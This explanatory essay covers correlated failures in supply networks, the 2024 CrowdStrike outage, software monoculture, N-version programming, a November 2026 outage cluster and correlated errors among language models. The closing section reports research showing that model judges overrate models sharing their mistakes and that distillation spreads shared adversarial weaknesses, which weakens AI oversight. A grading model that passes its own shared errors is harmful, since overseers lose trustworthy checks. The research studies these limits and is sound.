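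The four worst-affected prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output. Their growth fell by 2.2 percentage points, which would have taken just 0.1 points off national growth if the damage had stayed there. Carvalho and colleagues estimated the actual loss at 0.47 points, compared with average growth of 0.6% a year over the previous decade. They calculated that the loss would have been 0.21 points without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of Japan. On these figures, those links account for more than half of the loss.

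The figures for individual firms are firmer than the national estimate, which comes from a model that depends on how easily firms can replace one input with another. The agency's records list who traded with whom but not how much. Power shortages reached well beyond the disaster area. Even so, it's hard to explain why the effect declines steadily from direct partners to indirect ones without the supply links.

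The same model gives a larger loss for an earthquake that seismologists expect in the Tokai region, a center of Japanese manufacturing. Carvalho and colleagues estimate a more than 10% chance that such an earthquake will reduce national growth by up to 2.17 percentage points within 30 years.

### How a diversified network can collapse

The pigment shortage and the slump in Japan both began in one place. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2021) showed in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* that a network can also collapse without any large failure, when every supply link becomes slightly less reliable.

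In the model, each firm needs m inputs and has n possible suppliers for each one. Suppliers must tailor these inputs to the firm, as Rolls-Royce did when it designed an engine for the Airbus A380. Each link to a supplier works with probability x, independently of the others. A link might fail because of a strike, a late shipment or a misread specification. A firm can produce if, for every input, it has a working link to at least one supplier that can itself produce. The same condition applies to those suppliers and to their own suppliers, continuing up the chain to firms that need only ordinary goods.

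Let r be the probability that a supplier can produce. It then delivers with probability xr, and all n suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − xr)ⁿ. The firm gets that input with probability 1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ, and it gets all m inputs with that probability raised to the power m. In a very long chain a firm is in the same position as its suppliers, so its own chance of producing must also be r:

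r = (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ

With two inputs and two suppliers for each, one can solve this by hand. Write u for xr. The right-hand side becomes u²(2 − u)² and the left-hand side is u/x, so any solution other than zero must satisfy

1/x = u(2 − u)²

For u between 0 and 1, the expression on the right peaks at 32/27, when u = 2/3. If x is below 27/32, or about 0.844, then 1/x is above that peak and the only solution is r = 0. The share of firms that can produce is about 86% at x = 0.85, 79% just above the threshold, and zero at x = 0.84.

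The jump occurs because unreliability can build up from tier to tier. Above the threshold, a second supplier makes up for the failures that come down the chain, and r settles at a steady level. Below it, each tier is a little less reliable than the tier that supplies it. May's random ecological communities lose stability in a similarly sudden way.

The jump occurs only with both features of the model. If a firm needs only one tailored input, output still falls to zero at x = 0.5, but it does so smoothly. If firms can instead pick from a market where every seller can produce, 95% of firms still operate at x = 0.84.

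Adding a third supplier for each input lowers the threshold from 0.84 to about 0.65. If production instead needs a third input and each input has two suppliers, the threshold rises to about 0.90. Both figures assume that suppliers fail independently.

A complete collapse also requires a chain far longer than most real ones. After 2011, for example, Toyota mapped its suppliers through as many as ten tiers. The table applies the formula one tier at a time, for two inputs and two suppliers.

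| Chance that each link works (x) | Firms able to produce after 1 tier | After 10 tiers | In a very long chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 96% | 87% | 86% |
| 0.84 | 95% | 83% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 42% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 88% | under 0.1% | 0% |

With ten tiers, a fall in x from 0.85 to 0.84 reduces output by only four percentage points, and output would take about fifty tiers to vanish at 0.84. Output therefore falls steeply as x declines, rather than collapsing at a single threshold. The drop is still steep enough to matter, since a fall from 0.85 to 0.75 stops nearly all production after ten tiers but leaves 88% of firms working after one.

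Calvó López and Golub compare this kind of failure to what would happen in a city if each traffic light went out at random for an hour or two a day. No single outage would matter much, but together they could stop traffic across the city. Calvó López and Golub see the port congestion of 2021 as an example, because it affected a large share of the world's supply links at once. Tighter credit, slower courts or an epidemic might do the same.

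### Why firms can settle at the edge

Firms can pay to make their links stronger. They visit suppliers' plants, question odd instructions, look for additional sources, and build personal ties that help when something goes wrong. Elliott and colleagues found that firms often invest too little to keep the network well away from a collapse that would ruin most of them, although someone planning for the whole network would always invest enough.

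Suppose x is 0.85 for every link, so about 86.3% of firms can produce. If one firm strengthens its links to 0.86, its chance of producing rises to 87.2%. If all firms do so, everyone's chance rises to 90.2%. Most of the benefit of a stronger link therefore goes to the firm's customers and their customers, whom the firm ignores when it decides how much to spend. This gap grows very large close to the threshold, where the planner sees a large gain in output from a small outlay but a single firm still sees only a modest gain of its own.

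This explains why firms spend too little. They stop at the edge, rather than somewhere safer, because they have more reason to invest there. Suppose good relations with suppliers become more expensive to maintain and every firm lets x fall a little. This has little effect until x nears the threshold, where any further fall makes suppliers much less reliable and stops many competitors from producing. Each firm then has more reason to invest, both because it can no longer count on its suppliers and because it earns more when fewer rivals are producing. Firms stop cutting back, and the network settles near the threshold, where a small general shock can make it collapse.

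This happens over a range of costs. Elliott and colleagues proved it for firms that need three or more inputs, and their numerical results suggest that it holds for two. A planner would either spend enough to keep the network away from the point where a small shock can stop production or, if links were too expensive, not build the network. Warning the firms that a shock could come may not help, because each may still leave the extra spending to the others, even if they all wish that everyone spent more.

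Companies deal with isolated failures every week, but these would not reveal the danger, because they average out in a network this large. It is also hard to tell how close a real network is to the point where a small shock would stop production, since site visits and trust between managers are hard to observe and nearly impossible to write into a contract. The result shows that sensible firms can end up in a fragile network, but not how often they do.

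Some evidence supports the most important assumption, that firms can't easily replace one input with another. Elliott and colleagues cite work by Barrot and Sauvagnat, which found that when a natural disaster hits one supplier, its customers' other suppliers also lose business. Those suppliers would gain business if they sold substitutes for the missing input. They lose it because their customers need the inputs together, as a carmaker needs both engines and gearboxes.

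### Who pays for a backup

The same problem arises without long chains or thresholds. Suppose a company makes brake valves from a special steel, and its only supplier has a 10% chance of failing each year. A stoppage costs the company $20 million and its customers another $40 million, so society loses $60 million. A second supplier would cost $3 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a stoppage to 0.5%.

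The backup cuts the risk by 9.5 percentage points. This saves the company 9.5% of 20, or 1.9, and saves society 9.5% of 60, or 5.7. Society would gain 2.7 a year from the backup, but the company would lose 1.1, so it doesn't buy it.

Its customers could cover the missing 1.1, since together they would save 3.8. But if ten customers would each save 0.38, none will pay the 1.1 alone, and each would rather the others paid. Customers several tiers away may never have heard of the company.

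The backup is worth less if the two sources tend to fail together. Suppose both buy ore from the same mine, so the second is also down in 60% of the years when the first fails. The backup then removes only 4 points of risk and saves society 2.4, which is less than it costs. *Endogenous Fragility in Opaque Supply Chains* (Titton, 2024) models firms that can't see whom their suppliers buy from. In the model, these firms have to allow for hidden overlap, so an extra supplier looks less valuable to them and they diversify too little.

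Titton also solved the model with full information, as if firms had published their supplier lists. Each firm faced a smaller risk of disruption, but large disruptions across the whole network became more likely. Calvó López and Golub are more hopeful about disclosure. They want governments to collect data on supply links, as governments did for banks after 2008, and they expect language models to help by turning emails and earnings calls into figures on strained suppliers. A regulator that can see an overlap may be able to act on it, which a single buyer seldom can.

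Competition can also weaken a firm's motive to prepare for a failure that would hit its rivals too. When Hurricane Katrina flooded the only US plant that made Folgers coffee, the owner hurried to reopen it because rivals were ready to fill the shelves. A firm has less to fear from a shock that also stops its rivals. After a storm damaged New York's phone networks in 2012, an AT&T executive said that every carrier had suffered and that AT&T's own tests found little difference between them. Sheffi and Lynn consider this attitude rational for a single company. In the valve example, a stoppage that also hit competitors would cost the company less than 20, so the backup would be worth even less to it.

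### Pricing, capacity and subsidies

The valve company underinvests because others bear most of the loss. Capponi, Du and Stiglitz (2024), in *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?*, find that the way suppliers set prices gives them another reason to underinvest. In their model, suppliers have to install capacity before they know demand. A supplier with ample capacity has lower costs when demand is high, but competition makes it pass part of the saving on to customers. If it builds too little, its costs rise, but prices rise too, so it can protect its profit at its customers' expense. Suppliers anticipate this, so they tend to build too little.

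The result depends on two conditions. First, suppliers have market power because there are few of them and their products are imperfect substitutes. Second, firms cannot insure against many of the shocks they face. They can order in advance at an agreed price or buy later at the spot price on the day, but no one sells a contract for every contingency. Under these conditions, capacity is too low even without rare disasters or risk aversion.

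Capponi and colleagues compare firms with a planner who has the same information. This planner would also leave some shocks uncovered, because idle capacity costs money, so a shortage doesn't always prove a failure. But the paper shows only the direction of the firms' error, so a government can't use its model to work out how much extra capacity to pay for.

In Elliott and colleagues' model, a perfect spot market removes the sudden collapse. Capponi and colleagues find that relying too heavily on spot purchases makes underinvestment worse, since suppliers then have no guaranteed demand to build for. The two results are compatible because a perfect market would let every firm find a working seller, while actual sellers can run out and charge more when they are about to. More than 30 British energy companies failed in 2021 and 2022 when wholesale gas prices soared and they had not bought enough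 in advance.

Capponi and colleagues suggest subsidizing capacity, encouraging advance orders, and making it easier to expand production, swap inputs and enter the market. They consider the subsidy the most practical of these, though a government would still have to decide which firms should get it.

*Resilience in Vertical Supply Chains*, by Grossman, Helpman and Sabal, derives the best policy for a supply chain with any number of tiers, in which firms invest in protecting themselves and bargain with their suppliers and customers. Ideally, governments would subsidize both resilience and purchases of inputs, and the right rates for each tier would then depend only on how that tier produces. But governments can seldom subsidize every transaction between firms. When they can't, they should subsidize resilience more heavily in earlier tiers than in later ones, as long as buyers don't have more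 bargaining power in the later tiers.

Grossman and colleagues explain the reasoning in slides on the paper. An upstream firm's reliability benefits more firms further down the supply chain. Each of those firms also adds a markup, which reduces final sales and gives the upstream firm less reason to invest. The advice fits the pigment factory well, since its closure affected a whole industry. But it is harder to follow, because car makers themselves had trouble finding the firms that most need support.

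After a stoppage, suppliers sometimes pay for redundancy without a subsidy. Tierney reports in *Production restored at Japan paint pigment plant* that when the Onahama plant reopened, Merck announced it would also start making Xirallic in Germany by the end of the year.

### When substitution is fast enough

In all these models, firms have limited ways to improvise, but an economy can substitute far better than any one firm in it. In early 2022, Germany got 55% of its gas from Russia, and the head of the chemical company BASF warned that cutting ties "would mean the destruction of the entire German economy". Russia closed the Nord Stream 1 pipeline in August, but the German economy still grew by nearly 2% that year and had only a slight recession in the winter.

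Calvó López and Golub describe how firms managed with less gas. Munich's energy supplier converted two heating plants to oil, and the screw maker Würth switched to electricity. Wiegand Glass began heating its melting tanks with light fuels, although lobbyists had said that glass makers could not replace gas. Production of ammonia, which requires a lot of gas, fell steeply, but fertilizer makers bought chemicals from abroad and their output stayed surprisingly stable. A group of economists had correctly predicted a small overall effect by allowing for such substitution.

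This is strong evidence against treating a nation's total dependence on an input as its likely loss, but weaker evidence that economies can generally cope with losing an input. Growth for 2022 includes the seven months before the pipeline closed, and it doesn't show how much Germany would have grown with cheap gas. Firms also had half a year's warning after the invasion. And German buyers could import ammonia only because the shock had not also cut off gas to producers elsewhere.

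Other shortages lasted much longer. Sheffi and Lynn doubted in 2014 that the world had ever seen a systemic supply disruption, meaning a widespread and lasting shortage without alternatives. The 2021 chip shortage came much closer to one. Car makers lost $210 billion in sales that year, and General Motors temporarily stopped most of its North American plants.

Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, explain why a shock can do much more damage before people have time to adjust than after. Suppose the $500 billion market for integrated circuits loses 5% of its productivity. At first, 5% of the circuits are missing, and so are 5% of all the products that contain them. Those products are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is about $250 billion. Once everyone has had time to adjust, circuits cost about 5% more to make, and the loss is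 only about $25 billion.

The larger figure is an upper bound, because the loss is smaller if some manufacturers buy from unaffected suppliers or use a design that needs a different part. Over the following months, rising prices also direct scarce chips to the products where they are worth most. Research on actual disasters fits this pattern. Barrot and Sauvagnat found that firms could hardly replace one input with another within three months, while Carvalho and colleagues found that they could do so to some extent within a year.

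Whether an economy can replace a missing input in time therefore depends largely on how long finding a replacement takes and how long stocks last. When General Motors idled a truck plant in Louisiana for a week in 2011, its dealers had 70 days' worth of finished trucks. The pigment factory was closed for 58 days. A new source of chips can take months or years to build, and manufacturers soon use up their stocks. Electricity is an extreme case because consumers store so little of it. Elliott and Jackson quote the economist Larry Summers, who imagined colleagues arguing that losing 80% of its electricity could shrink an economy by only 3%, since electricity was just 4% of output.

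Even when a substitute exists, it may need approval before manufacturers can use it. In 2012 an explosion closed a German plant that made almost half of the world's supply of a chemical used in nylon 12, the only material that car makers had qualified for fuel and brake lines. Car makers avoided shutdowns by redesigning parts and rushing alternatives through their tests. Sheffi and Lynn call this a near miss. Stocks can give firms time for such work, and a firm that has already qualified a second material needs less time.

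Specialization makes these substitutes scarcer. In Elliott and Jackson's model, cheaper transport leads each country to specialize in what it makes at the lowest cost, until one place supplies everyone with a given input. Disruptions then become rarer because they can start in fewer places. But when one occurs, no other producer of that input is running, so the loss reaches the upper bound.

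## The CrowdStrike outage and the risk of identical software

When the only factory that makes a pigment closes, its customers can use up their stocks while they look for a substitute. Software users don't get that time, because a vendor can change the copy on every customer's machine within minutes. On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and government offices.

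### One field too many

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called the Falcon sensor, which watches their computers for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike also sends the sensor small data files that describe attackers' latest methods. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the sensor and these files. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a new version of the sensor that could detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of these checks listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

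The mistake did no harm for almost five months because the first four checks CrowdStrike sent to customers had a wildcard in the 21st field, as did its test files. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor didn't need to read the value. On July 19 CrowdStrike sent a check that needed the 21st value. Its validation program passed the file because that program was also written for a sensor that supplied 21 values. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and read past the end of the list.

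When an ordinary program makes this error, it closes and the user opens it again. Part of the Falcon sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the same error stops the whole computer. CrowdStrike puts it there because code in the kernel can monitor everything else on the machine. It loads early in startup so that it can catch malicious programs that also start early. Because the sensor loaded so early and had saved the faulty file to disk, a restarted computer generally loaded the file again and crashed.

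CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It reached only Windows machines that were online during those 78 minutes and had a recent version of the sensor. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

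Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the remedy, which was to start each computer in safe mode, a stripped-down form of Windows, and delete the file. Disk encryption added another step, which TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* covers. CrowdStrike had sent the file to millions of machines at once, but technicians had to remove most copies one machine at a time. It took ten days to get about 99% of the sensors back online. The same instructions worked for every machine, so recovery was probably faster than it would have been if the machines had failed in different ways.

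### Why less than 1% was enough

Microsoft said the disruption was so large because CrowdStrike's customers are large organizations that run critical services. The clustering of failures within each organization also mattered.

Suppose an airline checks in passengers at 20 computers. If 1% of the world's computers failed at random, the airline would have about a one in a thousand chance of losing three or more of them. But companies have good reason to install security software on every machine, since a single unprotected computer can let an attacker in. When that software fails, the airline loses all 20 computers at once, along with any spares that run it, even though under 1% of computers worldwide have failed.

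### The argument over monoculture

Seven security experts had warned of something similar two decades earlier. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues' *CyberInsecurity* (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger, because nearly every computer had the same flaws. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States. The experts worried mainly about worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next. They pointed out that spare computers are a cheap protection against random faults but don't protect against an attack that can also reach the spares. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in any critical industry or government. The trade association that published the report had long opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases, and Daniel Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after it came out, as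 CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) recounts.

The CrowdStrike outage only partly supports the warning. The 2024 crashes had a common cause and were not a cascade like a worm's, because no computer infected another. Macs and computers running the Linux operating system kept working, so a company that followed the 50% rule would have kept at least half its computers running. But the rule limits only operating systems, so other shared software can still make a company's computers fail together. CrowdStrike makes sensors for Macs and Linux too, and if the same kind of mistake had affected all its sensors, mixing operating systems would not have helped.

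Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later expressed doubts in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). He noted that the virulent Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. He also thought that two systems were little better than one, and that a mixed network could be less secure because an attacker can enter through a flaw in either system.

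Whether he was right about two systems depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each operating system has a 10% chance per year of a flaw that disables every machine running it. A company that uses one system has a 10% chance of losing all its machines. If it splits them evenly between two systems whose flaws are independent, it has a 19% chance of losing at least half and a 1% chance of losing them all. On average it loses 10% of its machines either way. For a company guarding secrets, one break-in may be as bad as two, so the split nearly doubles the risk. For a hospital that can get by on half its computers, the split cuts the risk of having to close from 10% to 1%.

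*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop held for the US Air Force, which planned to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. The report classifies attacks by the weakness they exploit.

| Kind of attack | What it exploits | Effect of making all machines alike |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up the machine | Helps, because experts can perfect a single setup |
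| Technology | Flaws in the software itself | Hurts, because one attack works everywhere |
| Trust | Machines that rely on one another too readily | Helps, because a mixed group offers more ways in |

The report advised the Air Force to go ahead with identical machines but to add diversity automatically. Windows Vista, for instance, could place parts of the operating system at random positions in memory. An attack written for one arrangement then usually fails on another after two to four instructions. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) also concluded that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defense. This combination provides some of the protection of many different products without the work of maintaining them.

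This advice rests on the belief that configuration mistakes were then the most common weakness, which the workshop had no data to check. The advice is also about defending against attackers. Automated diversity typically turns a break-in into a crash, which is better than stolen data. CrowdStrike's customers had no break-in to stop, and their problem was already a crash, so rearranging memory would have done little for them.

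### Programs that fail together without sharing code

Buying two products helps only if they fail at different times. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, independently of the others, the majority fails on about three inputs in a million.

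*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test of the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

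Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

For some pairs, the excess was far more than tenfold. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. The Irvine program was right on 99.9% of all cases, yet it would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia one. However, 126 of the 162 possible pairs with one program from each university never failed together, partly because some programs never failed at all. The fact that different people wrote two products therefore doesn't show that one can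 back up the other.

The students had some of the same misconceptions even though they shared no code. The program had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several mistakes that appeared in other people's programs.

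Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one fairly small program and might not extend to others, and they didn't conclude that using several versions is pointless. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI and again found more joint failures than independence would predict, 429 rather than 115. Single programs failed on an average of 387 cases in a million. Majority voting among three programs cut that by two-thirds, to 131, though the figure would have been below one if the failures had been independent.

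### What diversity costs

Schneier thought that running half a company on Windows and half on Linux would cost more than running one system, but less than twice as much, because some of the expertise overlaps. He also thought a single system run by experts was far safer than two run by people who knew each less well. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) objected to Geer's argument because staff would have to watch for flaws in both systems. If the same number of people have more patches to test, they will install some later, which gives attackers more time to exploit known flaws.

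Uniform systems also have advantages outside security. Staff who move to another office need less retraining, and the organization can spread the cost of a good training course over more people.

Few organizations will duplicate everything at this price. Knight and Leveson expected designers to duplicate only the functions whose failure would do the most damage. A hospital, for example, might keep a few computers in each ward that run a different operating system, use a different security vendor, and hold a recent copy of patients' medication lists. These computers wouldn't have crashed on July 19, though they would be little use for ordinary work.

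### Staged release

A vendor can also keep a single product and make its copies less likely to all fail at once by releasing updates in stages. It sends an update first to a small group of machines, watches them for a while, and sends it to a larger group only if nothing has gone wrong.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent the data files to everyone at once, because they were meant to counter new attacks quickly. After the outage, it began releasing these files in stages too, and let customers choose when and where to install them.

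If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1% of the affected machines first, noticed the crashes, and withdrawn it before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If those 85,000 had all belonged to one airline, though, that airline would still have had to stop checking in passengers. A customer can avoid this by putting its own machines in different stages of the rollout.

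Staging catches only faults that show up soon after installation. The sensor version with the missing value had gone through CrowdStrike's normal release process months earlier, and none of the machines that received it crashed, because no file yet required the 21st value.

Waiting also leaves machines without the update's protection. CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* warned that a sensor with its updates paused keeps working but becomes less effective over time. The choice can be put as an inequality. Let p be the chance that an update crashes the machines that install it, and c the cost of a crash. Let q be the chance that attackers break into a waiting machine because it lacks the update, and d the cost of a break-in. If the first stage reliably catches a bad update, waiting is worthwhile for the remaining machines when

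p·c > q·d

Suppose one update in 10,000 causes crashes, and waiting an hour to install an update carries a one in a million chance of a break-in. Waiting is then worthwhile unless a break-in does more than 100 times as much harm as a crash. This calculation treats each machine separately, so it understates the case for waiting, since a crash does more harm when it hits everyone at once. But if attackers learn to exploit new flaws faster, the chance of a break-in during the wait rises, and vendors have reason to shorten the wait or skip it.

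### Seven outages in a week

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, several large American organizations had serious technical failures. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists six of them and the causes known at the time. A seventh organization, the National Security Agency (NSA), also lost a classified network.

| Organization | What stopped | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email, Teams and other services in 74 countries and territories, for nearly a day | A bug introduced in July, which spread when safeguards meant to contain regional problems failed |
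| Workday | Business software at more than 10,000 companies | An unintended connection between its disaster-recovery system and its live databases |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | All departures in the country, for four hours | A telecommunications failure that overloaded routers |
| United Airlines | Departures, because pilots couldn't get final aircraft weights | None beyond a companywide technical problem |
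| JPMorgan Chase | Customers' logins and payments | A software bug |
| Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and the App Store | An internal update |
| NSA | A classified internal network | Rushed patching |

The US government said it had "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that an attack had caused them, and Kerravala also found no connection. The cause of the FAA's outage was the least certain. It began with a router that technicians had just installed at a small radar site in Arkansas. A week later, Barmann (2026) wrote in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* that nobody could yet say whether the device was defective, someone had made a mistake, or someone had tampered with it.

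The NSA outage has the clearest connection to AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence attributed it to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Barmann sees the same pattern in most of the other outages, but their stated causes give this little support. Wrongly connecting a disaster-recovery system to live data is a different sort of mistake, and Microsoft denied that its outage stemmed from AI.

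So many failures in one week look like more than coincidence, but independent events bunch together more often than most people expect. Suppose large outages occur independently, once a week on average. The chance of three or fewer in a given week is

e⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) = 0.981

The chance that all 52 weeks of a year stay at three or fewer is 0.981 to the 52nd power, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one week with four or more is about 63%.

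If large outages average one a week, the chance that any given year includes a week with seven is only 0.4%. That figure depends heavily on the average, and therefore on what counts as a large outage.

| Average number of large outages per week | Chance of a week with four or more in a year | Chance of a week with seven or more in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 2 | Over 99.9% | 21% |
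| 3 | Over 99.9% | 83% |

People also count more incidents once they suspect a pattern. After Microsoft's services and the country's airports had failed in the same week, United's delayed departures looked like part of a series. In a quiet month, few people other than the airline's passengers would have remembered them. The stated causes are better evidence than the number of failures, and they suggest separate accidents.

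### How patching can link separate failures

Even so, organizations that patch at the same time can fail at the same time. In the simplest case, they all install the same bad patch, as in the CrowdStrike outage. But their failures can also cluster when every patch is different and no two organizations share a fault.

Suppose there are still 52 large outages a year, but 20 of them fall in four weeks when everyone is rushing to patch. Those weeks average five outages each, and the other 48 average two-thirds of an outage. Even though the outages within any week are independent, the chance of at least one week with seven or more rises from 0.4% to about 66%. Investigators would find a different bug behind each outage, as they did in November, and could easily miss that the rush had made all of them more likely.

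There is good evidence that companies are rushing to release and install patches. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November alone, according to *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026), and Apple fixed more than 300 in a single release the month before. When Brett Goldstein ran technology for the city of Chicago, his team would let a patch "bake in", waiting to see whether it broke anything for others. This was in effect a staged release without a vendor to organize it, and it works only if others install the patch first. Goldstein thinks there is no longer time to wait. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likewise said that the company now had to deploy fixes "instantaneously" that it would once have tested more carefully. Barmann adds that companies used to install patches on weekend nights, when few people were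 online, and now do so in the middle of the week.

These changes make a bad patch more likely and increase the number of people it affects. This evidence doesn't measure how many outages the rush has caused, and officials blamed it for only one of the seven outages in November. The patches also remove flaws that would let a single attack succeed everywhere. Geer and colleagues noted that the Slammer worm exploited a flaw six months after a patch for it came out, so waiting to patch has caused mass failures too.

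Organizations that depend on each other could at least avoid patching at the same time. Two neighboring hospitals might install an urgent patch on different nights, so that one could take the other's patients if the patch caused problems. The second hospital would be exposed for an extra night, which makes sense only if attackers usually need longer than that to exploit the flaw. In November the NSA told organizations to immediately patch flaws in the software behind most of the world's websites or go offline, and attackers were using those flaws within days.

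## Language models that make the same mistakes

A hospital could buy AI scribes from two companies, run them in different data centers and update them on different nights, so that one would usually keep working if the other stopped. But both might write the same wrong dose into a patient's note, and comparing the two notes would not reveal the mistake.

Language models from different companies can make the same mistakes for several reasons. They learn from much of the same public text, so they can all pick up a false belief that is common in it. Most also share a basic design, the transformer, and their developers refine them in similar ways, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) suggested all three explanations but could not separate their effects.

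Developers also train models, often smaller ones, on the outputs of other models, a method called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many different misleading inputs it takes to fool most of a group of models. In a test with small image classifiers, training on a common teacher's labels lowered that number. Each classifier by itself remained about as hard to fool as before, so testing each model separately would not reveal the shared weakness. Groups of language models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 or Claude also seemed to share more weaknesses than the models they came from.

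### How often models agree on a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards, Helm and HuggingFace, that record models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

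| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

The chance figures differ because Helm's questions have three wrong options each, while most of HuggingFace's have nine. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than they would by chance.

The 60% is a share of only the questions that both models get wrong. If both are wrong on 2% of all questions, they give the same wrong answer on about 1.2% of all questions.

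Some pairs of models made nearly identical mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of Helm's questions, and on those they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A customer who bought one to check the other would have caught almost none of these errors.

Models agreed more on wrong answers if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. On HuggingFace, sharing a company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. For two Helm models from different companies, the researchers' equation predicts 60% agreement if both have average accuracy and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

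Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with another measure. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike. Goel and colleagues correct for this with

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

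Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each option. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate groups had higher scores.

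Both studies tested models that are now at least a year and a half old, mostly on multiple-choice questions. They don't show whether the trend has continued in today's far more capable models, or how similar models' mistakes are in longer work such as a clinical note.

### When one model checks another

Developers increasingly use one model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. The grading model can't catch a mistake that it would also make.

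Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of four-option questions. An equally accurate checker answers each question itself and flags any difference. If their errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong options, the checker misses a wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.33%, of questions. But if the checker is also wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it misses a wrong answer on 3% of questions, nine times as many. The checker is still worth having because it catches seven in ten of the model's mistakes, but anyone who assumed the errors were independent would be far too confident in it.

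Kim and colleagues graded models against a judge model's answers instead of the correct ones. The judge generally overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were mistaken.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade open-ended answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the graded models' accuracy. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral grade.

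Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. They improved most on tasks where the two models' mistakes had differed. This finding is a correlation, because nobody yet knows how to make one model less similar to another without also making it worse.

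### How much agreement should we expect?

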